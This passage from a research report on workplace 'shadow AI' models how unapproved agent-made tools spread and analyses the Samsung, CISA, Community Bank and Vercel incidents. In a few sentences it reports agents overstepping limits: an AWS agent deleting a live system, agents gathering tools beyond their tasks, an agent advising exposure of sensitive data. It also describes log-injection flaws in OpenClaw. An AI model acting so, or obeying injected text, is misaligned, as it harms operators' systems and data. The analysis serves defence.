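| 10% | 6 | 12 | 30 | Steady growth, 6 a year |
| 15% | 4.6 | 7.1 | 9.5 | Settles at 10 |

At a 5% retirement rate, the stock of tools would double about every 14 months even if employees stopped making them. At 15%, it settles at 0.5/(0.15 − 0.10) = 10 tools per employee. That is ten times the level for ordinary shadow IT in the same illustration, so Canale and Soulis don't expect retirement alone to bring a company back to its level before agents.

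However, the stock can grow large even if no tools make other tools. With no reproduction and a retirement rate of only 5%, it would also settle at 10 (0.5/0.05). A company could have a serious problem with forgotten scripts without being close to exponential growth.

### What a ban or an approved tool would change

In this model, an approved alternative reduces the number of people who use unapproved agents. Canale and Soulis also say that controls on what staff can install and narrower permissions for agents would slow the creation of tools, and that rules on automation would reduce the share of tools that are agents.

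The threshold doesn't depend on the number of users. Below the threshold, halving the number of users halves the final stock, from 10 tools per employee to 5 in the example. Above it, halving the number of users also halves the stock at any given date, but the stock keeps growing at the same rate, so in the long run it reaches a given size only about 14 months later. Approved agents can also leave behind unreviewed scripts, which the equation doesn't include.

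The model can also describe a ban that backfires, which Bello and Hastings's formula can't. In one example, a ban halves the number of users from the start, but the remaining users hide their tools, so the company retires 9% a month instead of 15%. For the first 25 months, the company has fewer unapproved tools than it would have had without the ban. After that it has more, and the number grows without limit. If hiding lowers the retirement rate only to 13%, the number settles at about 8 per employee, compared with 10 without the ban. The ban reduces the long-run number only if the retirement rate stays above 12.5%. The model is therefore compatible with either side of the argument about bans, depending on how much harder a ban makes it to find the remaining tools.

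### The rate nobody has measured

Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, the rate at which agents create more tools without a human involved. They also don't claim that any company is above the threshold. The starting assumption may not hold everywhere, since the managers whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed reported no evidence of unapproved agents.

Agents can make tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of research systems, describes agents that write a new function when existing ones fail, and others that collect tools beyond their assigned tasks. One system validates and registers each new tool before using it, which would make its tools easy to count.

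*CUAWright* (2026) reports measurements from OSWorld 2, a benchmark of computer tasks. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one program or script of its own in 89 tasks (84.8%). It created 776 such files in total and used 192 of them more than once. For example, when asked to find medical records among the files on a desktop, it wrote a tool that combined all the images into one so it could check them together.

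People had set all of these tasks, so the figures are closer to ρ than to σ. The agent made about seven files per task, so an employee who gave it one such task a week would generate about 30 files a month, compared with the 0.5 tools in the illustration. Most of those files would probably never run again, so anyone estimating ρ would have to decide whether a script that an agent used briefly and left in a folder counts as a tool.

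*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools that agents use, which are packaged in small programs called MCP servers. The share of new servers that showed signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. This is the nearest published measure to agents making tools for agents, but it doesn't give σ, because a server counts toward the 62% even if a human developer thought of it and had Claude Code write it. Stein also points out that counting public tools will stop working if agents build their own as they need them.

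A high value of σ might not be enough for exponential growth. Canale and Soulis treat the share of tools that are agents as constant, so the tools agents make must include the same share of agents as the rest of the stock. Suppose instead that agents make only plain scripts, which can't make anything, and that one in five of the tools employees make is still an agent. If each employee makes half a tool a month and 5% of tools are retired each month, the number of agents settles at two per employee. Together those agents make one script a month, so the total stock settles at 1.5/0.05 = 30 tools per employee. The same rates gave exponential growth in the original model. Growth therefore depends mostly on how often agents make other agents.

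The equation could not forecast the number of tools even if every rate were known. It is linear, meaning that each tool adds the same number of new ones however many already exist. At a 5% retirement rate, it predicts 177 tools per employee after five years and almost 3,500 after ten. Canale and Soulis recognize that people would run out of attention, computing budget or tasks worth automating long before that. A good fit to the first year's data wouldn't show that the equation holds in later years, because early growth can look the same whether or not it is about to slow.

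### Measurements that would test the models

Bello and Hastings propose a laboratory test with a language model running locally, a simulated store of company documents, scripted employees and detection software. The test could replace some of their assumptions with measured rates, such as the share of pasted documents the software catches. Because the employees are scripted, it couldn't measure how often real employees get annoyed by a block and use their phones instead.

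To test the effect of a ban, researchers would need to compare real employees in similar workplaces that have no rule, a written ban, an enforced block, or a block plus a good approved tool. They would count the sensitive documents that reached outside AI services, including those sent from phones. The difference between the workplaces with no rule and those with a written ban would measure the effect that the formula sets to zero.

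For the growth model, Canale and Soulis suggest running their detection program silently on a pilot group for a few weeks and collecting only totals. The totals would show how common unapproved agents are, but not what created them. Estimating σ would require recording whether a person requested each new tool or another tool made it, and whether the new tool can itself make tools.

Measuring the retirement rate takes longer, because a script for the quarterly accounts can sit unused for three months without being abandoned. Companies also don't retire every tool they find. *Leaving the Shadow* (Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2020), the interview study of 27 shadow systems mentioned earlier, reports that the companies, nearly all based in Germany, phased out four systems, replaced 11 and kept 12. Interviewees chose cases they considered critical or revealing, so these aren't typical rates.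 But if a company phased out or replaced the same proportion of the tools it found, and staff abandoned none, it would have to find 27% of its unapproved tools every month to retire 15%. Approving the rest would take them off the unapproved list, but any agents among them could go on making tools.

The estimates would also have to be precise. If the reproduction term is 0.10 and a company knows only that it retires between 8% and 12% of its tools each month, it can't tell whether the stock will level off at 25 per employee or keep growing.

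## The Samsung leaks of March 2023

Case reports show what employees did under a real policy, which was only an assumption in the two models. The most cited case comes from Samsung Electronics, where staff put confidential code and the text of a meeting into ChatGPT in March 2023. Samsung had just given them permission to use ChatGPT, along with a warning about what to enter, though many retellings give the impression that the employees were evading a ban or that the company had no rules.

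The news came from Jeong (2023), in *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, an article in the business magazine Economist Korea on March 30. Samsung had blocked ChatGPT in its workplaces because it feared leaks. On March 11 its chip division began to allow the tool because it wanted employees to keep up with a technology that depends on semiconductors. The device division, which makes phones and home appliances, kept the ban. In February, Samsung had held an online seminar on ChatGPT for its executives.

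The main safeguard was a notice asking staff to take care with information security and not to enter "private information". The English versions of Jeong's article are machine translations, so the original wording may have been clearer.

### Three requests for help

One employee got an error from a program that downloads data from a database of equipment measurements, so they copied all of the faulty source code into ChatGPT and asked for a solution. Another pasted in code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimize it. A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone and transcribed it with Clova, an app from the Korean internet company Naver. The employee then gave the text to ChatGPT to produce minutes.

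These everyday tasks required different amounts of confidential material. A programmer can often get help with an error by pasting only the few lines that cause it. Optimizing a program usually takes more of the code, and ChatGPT can't write minutes without a record of what people said. Telling staff to leave out anything confidential might therefore have worked for the faulty program, but it would have prevented almost any use of ChatGPT for the minutes.

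The meeting recording also went through Clova, an app from a second outside company, Naver. Blocking ChatGPT would not have prevented that, and a phone using mobile data bypasses the company network. Jeong does not report whether Samsung allowed Clova. If it didn't, the employee who wanted minutes used an unapproved tool as well as entering unapproved data. The other two employees were allowed to use ChatGPT and broke the rules only by what they typed into it.

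It is unclear whether they knew this. An engineer could take "private information" to mean personal details, and someone trying to fix a buggy script may not think of it as a trade secret.

### A limit of 1,024 bytes

As an emergency measure, Samsung limited each question to 1,024 bytes. Code mostly takes one byte per character, so the limit allows about 25 lines of 40 characters. Korean text normally takes three bytes per character, so it allows about 340 characters, or a few sentences. Entering the Korean transcript of an hour-long meeting would take around 50 prompts.

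The limit made large pastes tedious without requiring software to recognize confidential text, which is the hard part of data loss prevention. But it also hindered harmless requests, such as summarizing a long public report. It did not stop employees from entering short secrets, since a password or a production yield takes only a few bytes, and they could still have entered a long program in pieces.

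Samsung told staff about the leaks and began investigating the people involved, saying it would discipline them if necessary. It warned that it might block ChatGPT on the company network if something similar happened again. An innovation group within the chip division began considering an AI service that only Samsung could use. When Jeong asked about the leaks, a Samsung official said they were an internal matter and difficult to confirm.

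### A ban in a different division

The ban that made the case famous came a month later. Samsung announced it on April 28 in a memo to the device division, according to *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023). *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reports that Samsung confirmed the memo and that the ban took effect on May 1.

Bloomberg's *Samsung Bans Generative AI Use by Staff After ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023) gives the fullest account of Samsung's rules. Staff could not use generative AI on company computers, tablets or phones, or on internal networks. They could still use it on their own devices, as long as they entered nothing related to the company. Anyone who broke the rules risked dismissal.

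The familiar account that Samsung allowed ChatGPT, suffered leaks and then banned it combines the histories of two divisions. The leaks came from the chip division, but the memo went to the device division, which by Jeong's account had never lifted its prohibition. Samsung may have wanted to extend the ban to rival chatbots such as Google's Bard, or to state an existing rule more forcefully. The reports from that week don't explain why it sent the memo.

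| Period in 2023 | Chip division | Device division |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 11 | ChatGPT blocked | ChatGPT blocked |
| From March 11 | ChatGPT allowed, with a warning about data | ChatGPT still prohibited |
| After the leaks | Questions limited to 1,024 bytes | No reported change |
| From May 1 | Use sharply curtailed (Kim) or already forbidden (Jo) | Temporary ban on all generative AI on company devices and networks |

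The two reporters disagree about the chip division's response. Kim cites company officials who said the division was restricting the tools without banning them entirely, whereas Jo reports that it had told staff immediately after the leaks not to use them for work. According to Bloomberg, the memo dates the source code leak to April, but Jeong had reported the leaks in March, so either Samsung got the month wrong or an engineer leaked code again.

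Samsung also surveyed its device division that April, and 65% of respondents said the tools posed a security risk. That figure doesn't show how many of them used the tools anyway. Many of the employees Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed cared about security and still broke the rules, so awareness of a risk is a poor predictor of behavior.

Samsung was taking steps to block access to AI tools on company devices, but it had only a written rule for personal devices. An employee who wanted help with a confidential document could still type parts of it into one of these tools on a personal phone, with little chance that the company would notice.

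### Samsung's own models, then ChatGPT again

Samsung told staff that the restriction would last until it had a secure way for them to use generative AI. It was already building its own tools for translation, document summaries and software development. Jo reports that the company acknowledged these tools were needed because staff had been using outside chatbots to work more efficiently.

In November 2023, six months after the ban, Samsung introduced a family of models called Gauss. The language model could write emails, summarize documents and translate. A coding assistant called code.i helped developers write and explain code. These functions are close to what the three employees had wanted from ChatGPT.

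A year later, more than 60% of the device division's software developers were using code.i, according to The Korea Times (2024), which links Samsung's work on its own AI to growing demand from employees. This is a large share for an in-house product, though the developers had no approved outside tool to compare it with. The figure also does not show that they had stopped using other chatbots, since they could use code.i at the office and a personal account at home.

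Samsung still restricted outside AI services in 2025. According to TechBriefly (2026), it changed direction late that year, when it signed an agreement with OpenAI to resell ChatGPT Enterprise. In April and May 2026, the device division had 2,500 employees try ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and asked which they preferred, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"*.

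The division eventually adopted ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Nam (2026) reports in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* that the division's employees could use them from June 12, so the temporary ban had lasted just over three years. Samsung is also keeping Gauss because it connects to the company's internal systems.

The chip division had no date yet, but it did not wait long. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026), published on June 21, describes a deal that gives ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to all Samsung Electronics staff in Korea and to device staff elsewhere.

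Chip engineers in Korea are therefore getting back the tool they had in March 2023, this time under a contract that gives their employer more control over the data. It is less clear what they may paste into it. *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini* (Song, 2026) quotes Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University, who expects chipmakers to start with work unrelated to security. If Samsung does that, the measurement code could still be off limits, and an engineer with a bug in it would have to use an in-house tool or fix it by hand.

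### Where the data went

After the leaks, Samsung notified staff that anything they entered into ChatGPT went to an external server, and that the company could not retrieve it. Many accounts go further and claim that the model learned Samsung's secrets. This claim started with the first report, in which Jeong described the code as "learning data" for American companies. Dark Reading's *Samsung Engineers Feed Sensitive Data to ChatGPT, Sparking Workplace AI Warnings* cites security analysts who say that whatever users share with ChatGPT ends up as training data. The OECD's *Samsung Employees Leak Sensitive Data to ChatGPT, Raising AI Confidentiality Concerns* (2023), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, presents it as fact that Samsung's data was used for training.

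Gordon (2023) is more careful in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, writing only that OpenAI can train its models on what people submit. More would have to happen before a stranger saw Samsung's code. OpenAI would have to select those conversations for training and keep them after filtering. The model would have to memorize text that might have appeared only once, which is much less likely than memorizing text that appears many times. Someone would then have to enter a prompt that made the model reproduce it.

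None of these reports contains evidence that any of this happened. Jo wrote that it was unclear whether the information had reached other users, and Bloomberg's account of the memo describes disclosure to others only as something Samsung feared. But nobody can rule out disclosure, because a stranger who received a few lines of the measurement program would have no reason to connect them with Samsung. Even if no model ever trained on the code, Samsung had cause for concern because it no longer controlled who could read the copy or how long OpenAI kept it.

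Later accounts introduced other mistakes. TechRadar's *Samsung workers made a major error by using ChatGPT* (2023) applies the 1,024-byte limit to the planned in-house tool and replaces the meeting minutes with a presentation. Forrester's *Seriously, Stop Putting Consumer Data Into ChatGPT* says the employee asked ChatGPT to transcribe the recording, omitting Naver's role. Song writes that Samsung imposed a complete ban on outside generative AI in 2023, which Kim's report contradicts.

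The OECD's *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026), also AI-generated, is probably the most misleading version for other employers. It describes the case as an example of "unregulated" use, so a company that believes it may conclude that Samsung needed to give its staff a written warning, although Samsung had already given them one.

### Was the approved route too slow?

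Commentators soon used the leaks to argue against bans. Michael Rinehart of the data security company Securiti told Dark Reading that a secure path to a useful tool may work better than a block, which people may try to get around. But the three Samsung employees were using an approved tool, as the company had lifted its block on ChatGPT less than three weeks before the leaks.

The claim about slow routes fits better if it covers only confidential data. Samsung allowed ChatGPT for general use but gave engineers nothing comparable for secret code, so anyone who obeyed the warning had to debug without it. Debugging, optimizing code and writing minutes all take time, and ChatGPT offered a quick way to do them. On this reading, the employees used the fast route for ordinary material to handle confidential material too, instead of taking the slower one.

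However, nobody published the employees' explanations. They may have missed the notice or misunderstood it. Or they may have taken the new permission, and their executives' interest in ChatGPT, as a sign that managers wanted them to use it freely. Any of these would explain the three pastes, but the remedies differ. A secure tool for confidential code would help engineers who were short of time, while a notice with examples would help those who hadn't realized that source code counted as confidential.

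The 1,024-byte limit could have been a better test, because it suddenly made the approved route slower. If slowness pushes people toward unapproved tools, some chip engineers should have switched to other chatbots or to their own phones. Samsung's network records from before and after the limit might have shown some of this. But the result would have been hard to interpret, because the company warned its staff about the leaks and threatened discipline at about the same time.

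Samsung's change of policy in 2026 gives the claim some indirect support. The company had offered its own models for more than two years before it allowed outside ones, which suggests that Gauss alone was not good enough. But Samsung said it made the change because employees should be able to choose the best tool for each task and because the company needed to adopt AI faster. It did not say that employees had been ignoring the restriction, and a ban can do a company more harm than good even if everybody obeys it.

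### Why three leaks do not give a rate

The division that allowed ChatGPT had three leaks in under 20 days, while the device division, which prohibited it, had no reported leaks. This difference doesn't show that the prohibition worked, because a company can monitor permitted use on its own network far more easily than hidden use on personal phones. The prohibition may have prevented leaks, or it may only have kept Samsung from finding out about them.

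Three leaks do not show how often employees with access to a chatbot will enter something confidential, because that rate depends on how much the chip division used ChatGPT. If 10,000 employees each entered five prompts on each of the 14 working days between March 11 and March 30, they entered 700,000 prompts, or 233,000 for every known leak. If only 300 employees tried the tool and each entered ten prompts over the period, there was one known leak for every 1,000 prompts. Both calculations count only the leaks Samsung discovered, and if it discovered one in 20, the true number was 60.

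Other companies' leak rates are even harder to infer from this case. It became public because Samsung noticed the leaks and a reporter heard about them, and it drew wide attention partly because Samsung is well known. A company that never checks what its staff paste into AI tools has no known leaks to disclose, and one that finds a leak has good reasons to keep it quiet.

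## Later incidents in government, banking and software

Three later cases involve kinds of AI use not seen in the Samsung leaks. The head of a US government agency used a chatbot that the agency blocked for most staff, somebody put a bank's customer records into an unauthorized application, and an employee of a software company gave an AI service access to a work account, and attackers later exploited that access. The public evidence is fairly good on what data was involved but poor on why anyone chose these tools.

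### An exception for CISA's acting director

Madhu Gottumukkala joined the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks, in May 2025 and led it as acting director. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which blocked ChatGPT for its employees at the time. According to Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*, which summarizes a Politico story of January 27, 2026, Gottumukkala soon asked CISA's chief information officer for special access to ChatGPT and used it to upload sensitive files to the public version over the summer.

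According to TRT World's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploads sensitive files to public ChatGPT* (2026), the files were contracting documents marked "for official use only". US agencies use this label for unclassified information they don't intend to release.

The tool had approval, at least for a time, but it is unclear whether the exception covered these documents. CISA described the permitted use as "short-term and limited", which could refer to the number of weeks, the tasks or the kinds of file. In a letter to Gottumukkala, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee asked for the reasons behind the exception, any guidance that came with it and a list of every document uploaded (Grassley, 2026). If the exception did allow contracting documents, the agency made a bad decision, but the uploads were not shadow AI.

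Politico and CISA also gave different dates. Officials told Politico that security software had flagged the uploads in August, whereas CISA said Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. If the exception ended in July, an August upload would have been unauthorized. Both dates could also be right if a July upload was not flagged until a few weeks later. The agency's logs would show when the uploads took place.

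Other DHS staff could use DHSChat, the department's own chatbot, which keeps what they enter inside federal networks. Gottumukkala, who was new to the agency, may have wanted ChatGPT out of habit, or because DHSChat was worse, as the claim about slow approved routes would predict. The acting director also got access to ChatGPT by asking for it, which most employees facing the same block could not expect to do so easily. The case is therefore weak evidence of what employees do when such requests are refused.

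The uploads set off several automated alerts, and DHS began an internal review of whether the uploads had improperly exposed federal information, according to TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026). The alerts did not stop the documents from reaching ChatGPT.

There is no public evidence that anyone outside OpenAI read the documents. Grassley asked whether anyone had contacted the company to have them removed. If Gottumukkala used a personal plan, deleting the files that summer would not have erased them from OpenAI's systems, because the court order in the New York Times lawsuit was still in force.

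In its statement to Politico, CISA described the same policy as before, blocking ChatGPT by default and granting exceptions. Exceptions would be better if they specified which documents they covered, and Grassley's questions suggest that outsiders couldn't tell whether this one did.

### Customer records at Community Bank

On May 5, 2026, Community Bank, which has branches in southwestern Pennsylvania and West Virginia, learned that "an unauthorized artificial intelligence-based software application" had handled private customer information. The exposed information included names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth, according to the *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) that the bank's parent company, CB Financial Services, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

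US-listed companies must report a cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. CB Financial Services decided on May 7 that its incident was material because of "the volume and sensitive nature" of the information, and filed on May 11, two business days later. The bank's operations, payment systems and core technology had kept working, and the company expected no material effect on its finances.

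This seems the clearest example of shadow AI among the three because the bank itself called the application unauthorized, but the filing explains little about how it happened. Wilson Sonsini (2026), an alert from a US law firm, notes that the company disclosed neither the name of the application nor the number of customers affected. The filing also gives no date for the first use, so it is unclear how long records had been going into the application before May 5.

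The filing refers to an "internal incident" and mentions no employee, account or device. A more detailed version of the story, in which an employee used a personal account on a personal device, goes beyond what the filing says. In a passage quoted in *Cybersecurity 8-K Filed for ‘Shadow AI’* (2026), Wilson Sonsini's lawyers wrote that the improper use was "presumably by a bank employee". That is the most likely reading, though it could also have been a contractor working inside the bank.

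These details affect the remedy. If somebody pasted the records into a website from a bank computer, a web gateway or DLP software could have blocked the upload. If the records went through a personal phone, neither control would have detected the transfer, and the bank would need to find out how the records got onto the phone. If the application was an add-on to software the bank already used, the bank would need to check that software's settings first.

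The bank's approved alternative, if it had one, is also unknown. The bank may have offered an AI tool that was too slow or too limited, or a good one that this person hadn't heard of, or it may have expected staff to do the work by hand. People who argue that bans fail can cite Community Bank as an example of unauthorized use, but the case doesn't show whether the bank had a ban, let alone whether a ban had any effect.

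The bank had not explained how it discovered the incident, and said only in general terms that it was strengthening existing controls, adding others and improving its monitoring. The investigation into the cause was ongoing when the company filed.

Any harm would fall mainly on customers. A stranger with somebody's name, birth date and Social Security number can try to open a credit account in that person's name, and a Social Security number, unlike a password, is very hard to change. Somebody would first have to get the records from the company behind the application, for example through a breach or a dishonest employee there. The filing describes the information as "disclosed" but doesn't report any misuse.

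The effect on the company seems to have been small, as it had predicted. In its results for April to June, CB Financial Services (2026) reported a profit of $4.3 million, up from $3.9 million in the previous quarter, and attributed no cost to the incident. Its spending on contracted services was $54,000 higher than a year earlier because of outsourced information security. Even if the incident caused the whole increase, that would be about 0.5% of the quarter's operating expenses. Legal claims and later notification costs could still follow.

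Deposits, excluding those bought through brokers, grew by $69.5 million in the same quarter, mostly because of a new payments service for business clients. This growth is weak evidence that customers were unconcerned about the leak, because a household that moved its savings elsewhere after receiving a letter about it would barely change the total.

### An OAuth grant at Vercel

Vercel runs websites and applications for software developers, and is known for Next.js, a popular toolkit for building them. In April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had entered some of its internal systems, starting from an AI tool that an employee used. The employee had given the tool a standing permission, which the attacker stole, whereas the CISA and Community Bank cases involved somebody giving data to an AI service.

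The tool was the AI Office Suite from a small company called Context.ai. It offered agents that built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could also act in a user's other applications. From Vercel's bulletin and Context.ai's own statement, the sequence of permissions was roughly this:

1. The employee signed up with a Vercel work account and chose "Allow All". Context.ai then held a digital key, called an OAuth token, to the employee's Google account.
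2. An intruder got into Context.ai's systems and probably copied the tokens of some users.
3. The intruder used one token to take over the employee's Google account at Vercel, and from there reached the employee's account on Vercel's own platform.
4. That account led to an internal environment, where the intruder could read some settings that customers had stored.

These settings, called environment variables, often contain passwords or keys that a customer's program needs to run. Vercel stores those that a customer marks as "sensitive" in a form that nobody can read back, and it found no evidence that the attacker had accessed them. The others were readable, so an attacker could have obtained a customer's database password if a developer had not marked it as sensitive.

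Vercel (2026) first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later found a small number of additional accounts, but did not give a total. With GitHub, Microsoft and others, it checked the software packages it publishes for developers and found no tampering. A malicious change to a package could have spread to many other companies. The established harm is the exposure of customers' credentials and the work of replacing them. The attacker also demanded $2 million, according to The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool*.

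Context.ai noticed an intruder in March, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, warned one customer and closed the product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens too. Vercel disclosed the breach on Sunday, April 19, the same day that a hacker publicly claimed to have its data. Vercel did not explain in its bulletin how it discovered the breach. Its own monitoring may have caught the attacker, or it may have first learned of the breach from the hacker's announcement.

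If Context.ai or Vercel had revoked all such tokens in March, the intruder could not have used them afterwards. The Record describes the tool as installed on the employee's device, which is slightly misleading because uninstalling a program doesn't cancel a permission held on another company's servers.

#### Did Vercel approve the tool?

The public evidence doesn't show whether the Vercel employee had permission to use Context.ai. Vercel called it "a third-party AI tool used by a Vercel employee", and Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, wrote only that the employee "was using" it. Rauch also referred to Context.ai as a customer, so the employee may have had a business reason to try the product. Vercel did not answer questions from The Stack, a technology news site.

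Context.ai gave more detail in its statement, *Security Update* (2026). It said that Vercel was not a customer, but that at least one Vercel employee had signed up and Vercel's settings "appear to have allowed" such broad permissions. Context.ai has an interest in drawing attention to Vercel's settings, and Vercel to Context.ai's breach, but neither has contradicted the other on these facts.

Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* describes the tool as absent from Vercel's contracts and from any inventory of suppliers, but says the access "was already approved". The access was approved in a technical sense, because Google's systems accepted the grant when no setting prevented it. Approval by Vercel would require somebody there to have considered the tool and agreed to its use, or a rule that let staff choose such tools themselves. The tool's absence from the list of suppliers suggests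 that no formal review took place, but a company can also allow free tools without listing them.

The Vercel case is therefore probable but unconfirmed shadow AI. It also can't be used to test the claim about slow approved routes, because there is no information on whether Vercel offered another tool for making presentations or how long a request would have taken.

The Vercel attack shows how a technical block could work even if the approved route were terrible. An administrator can stop employees from connecting unreviewed applications to their work accounts. An impatient employee could then sign up with a personal Google account instead, a form of displacement. But a personal account doesn't give access to the company's systems, so an attacker who stole its token would get whatever files the employee had copied there and could not go directly into Vercel's systems. Moving the use out of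 sight usually makes matters worse, but it would have reduced the damage from this attack.

Vercel's bulletin lists several product changes, including stronger defaults for environment variables and easier ways to review account activity. These changes reduce the damage a future intruder could do. The bulletin lists no new limit on the applications Vercel's own employees may connect, although the company may have added one without announcing it. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, 2026.

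The security researcher Florian Roth, quoted in The Stack, blamed too much access and weak separation between systems. Roth was commenting on reports that the breach began with malware on a Context.ai employee's computer. The criticism applies equally to Vercel, where one employee's office account provided a route to customers' passwords. On this view, whether the tool was approved matters less, because an approved tool with the same token would have been just as useful to the intruder.

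### Companies that kept OpenClaw off work systems

Some employers had already tried to keep personal agents away from work accounts. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. Users can connect it to their email and chat, and let it read and write files and run commands on their computer.

In January, startup head Jason Grad warned the company's 20 employees about OpenClaw, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. Grad called the tool "unvetted and high-risk" and asked them to keep it off company hardware "and away from work-linked accounts". A ban that covered only company hardware would allow an employee to run the agent at home and connect it to a work mailbox, which would create the same kind of exposure as the grant at Vercel.

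The Wired report also quotes a Meta executive who told a team to keep OpenClaw off their usual work laptops or risk losing their jobs. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-generated summary, presents reports like this as a ban by Meta itself. An instruction to one team does not establish a company-wide ban, since other teams may have had different rules.

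CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* is a clearer example of a rule for a whole company. It forbids staff to install or use OpenClaw on company devices or in any environment the company manages, because such agents can act on a user's behalf. The alert lists four names because the project had changed its name twice within weeks. One of the four, Moltbook, is actually a website where agents post messages. An employee who reads the rule literally might be unsure what it forbids, and the list would cause the same problem for software that blocks tools by name.

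The OECD entry mentions two flaws in OpenClaw that justified caution. One let people bypass its login, and the other let outsiders insert text into its logs. Inserted log text is dangerous for an agent because the model may later read it and treat it as an instruction.

All three restrictions are written rules. The organizations that issued them presumably had technical controls too, but the published texts don't describe any, and there are no figures on how many employees obeyed. None of the three warnings offered a safer agent as an alternative, though Grad's use of "unvetted" suggests that the restriction might be lifted after a review. An employee who wants to try an agent this week therefore has to wait for approval, and the theories of workarounds would predict trouble in that situation.

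However, approval does not make an agent safe. In March 2026, Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* described an outage at Amazon Web Services, where a person had given an AI agent the wrong permissions. The agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing 13 hours of disruption. Like the Vercel breach, the outage depended on what an agent was allowed to access. At Meta, an employee followed an agent's advice and gave colleagues access to sensitive data, though the company found no evidence that anyone had looked at it. Neither account suggests that the agent was unapproved.

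### How the three cases became public

| | CISA, 2025 | Community Bank, 2026 | Vercel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What lacked approval | Perhaps the documents; the tool had a temporary exception | The application, and so its use with customer data | Unknown; probably the tool and its access to a work account |
| Approved alternative | DHSChat | Unknown | Unknown |
| How the organization found out | Automated alerts | Unknown | Unknown |
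| Established harm | Sensitive documents reached OpenAI | Disclosure of customers' identity data; no reported misuse | An attacker read customers' stored credentials |
| What changed | No reported change of policy | More controls and monitoring, without details | Product changes; no announced limit on staff tools |
| How the public found out | Officials spoke to Politico | A required report to the SEC | Vercel's bulletin, on the day of a hacker's claim |

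Most incidents never become public. The CISA story made the news because of who had uploaded the documents. If a junior contracts officer had uploaded the same files, the alerts might have led only to a conversation with a supervisor.

The Community Bank incident became public because the bank's parent is listed on a stock exchange and judged the incident to be material. A private company has no such duty to the SEC, although it may have to notify customers. Listed companies also have some discretion over what they report. Intelligize's *Shadow AI Lands on the SEC’s Radar* cites a collection of 153 cybersecurity-related 8-K filings in which CB's was the only one under Item 1.05 that expressly ruled out a financial impact. Other companies may have had similar leaks but reported nothing because they expected no effect on their results. Wilson Sonsini called CB's filing the first of its kind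 connected with shadow AI, but earlier incidents may have gone unreported.

The thief in the Vercel incident had a reason to advertise the data because they wanted to sell it. But there is usually no thief when an employee pastes a contract into a chatbot, and the chatbot provider has no reason to tell anyone about it.

Incidents are more likely to become public if they involve a famous person, a large leak or a criminal, so the published cases probably make the typical incident look more harmful than it is. Like the Samsung reports, they also understate the number of incidents.

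Undetected leaks could make the worse of two policies look better. Suppose one company gives its staff an approved chatbot and monitors it closely. In a year, it detects 10 of its 20 leaks of confidential data. Another company relies on a written ban, hardly monitors anything, and detects four of its 200 leaks. Anyone comparing the two companies' incident reports would conclude that the ban had worked better, although the company with the ban had ten times as many leaks.

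Correcting this would require the same search for leaks at companies chosen in advance, whether or not they had reported any, rather than more news stories. The Vercel case suggests that such a search might find many more leaks. According to Vercel, the breach of Context.ai's tool potentially affected hundreds of users at many organizations, but neither Vercel nor Context.ai has named any of the other organizations.

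## Interviews with managers of critical infrastructure

Interviews can reach organizations that have never had a public incident. From December 2025 to April 2026, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 managers from 27 organizations that provide communications, energy, or water and sewerage services. All but one of the organizations reported shadow AI, even though they have unusually strong reasons to keep unapproved AI out. Australian law requires such organizations to manage security risks and report cyber incidents, because a failure could cut off essential services.

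### Why the researchers chose managers

Ten of the organizations were in energy, ten in water and sewerage, and seven in communications. Most had between 101 and 5,000 employees. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks in government and industry and did not pay them. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered advanced AI more broadly, which left little time for detail on shadow AI.

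Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues chose to interview leaders because they see shadow AI as a governance failure, not purely individual behavior. A head of data can explain why the organization blocked one tool and tolerated another, and what its monitoring shows. An engineer who uses ChatGPT to write a report usually can't explain these things but does know what went into the prompt. The researchers accept that their interviews may under-represent frontline practice. They list only one of the 32 participants under security and risk, although some of the 18 executives and senior managers may also have overseen security.

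Three researchers coded the first six interviews together to agree on a set of themes. They then coded the rest separately and met regularly to compare interpretations. As is common in interpretive research, they did not calculate how often they agreed.

The researchers also chose not to publish how many managers raised each theme, because counts might look more representative than the sample allows and could reveal weaknesses in essential services. These reasons are fair, but without counts, "several participants" could mean four or fourteen. The study shows which explanations managers give for shadow AI, but not which is most common.

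### Use that began before the rules

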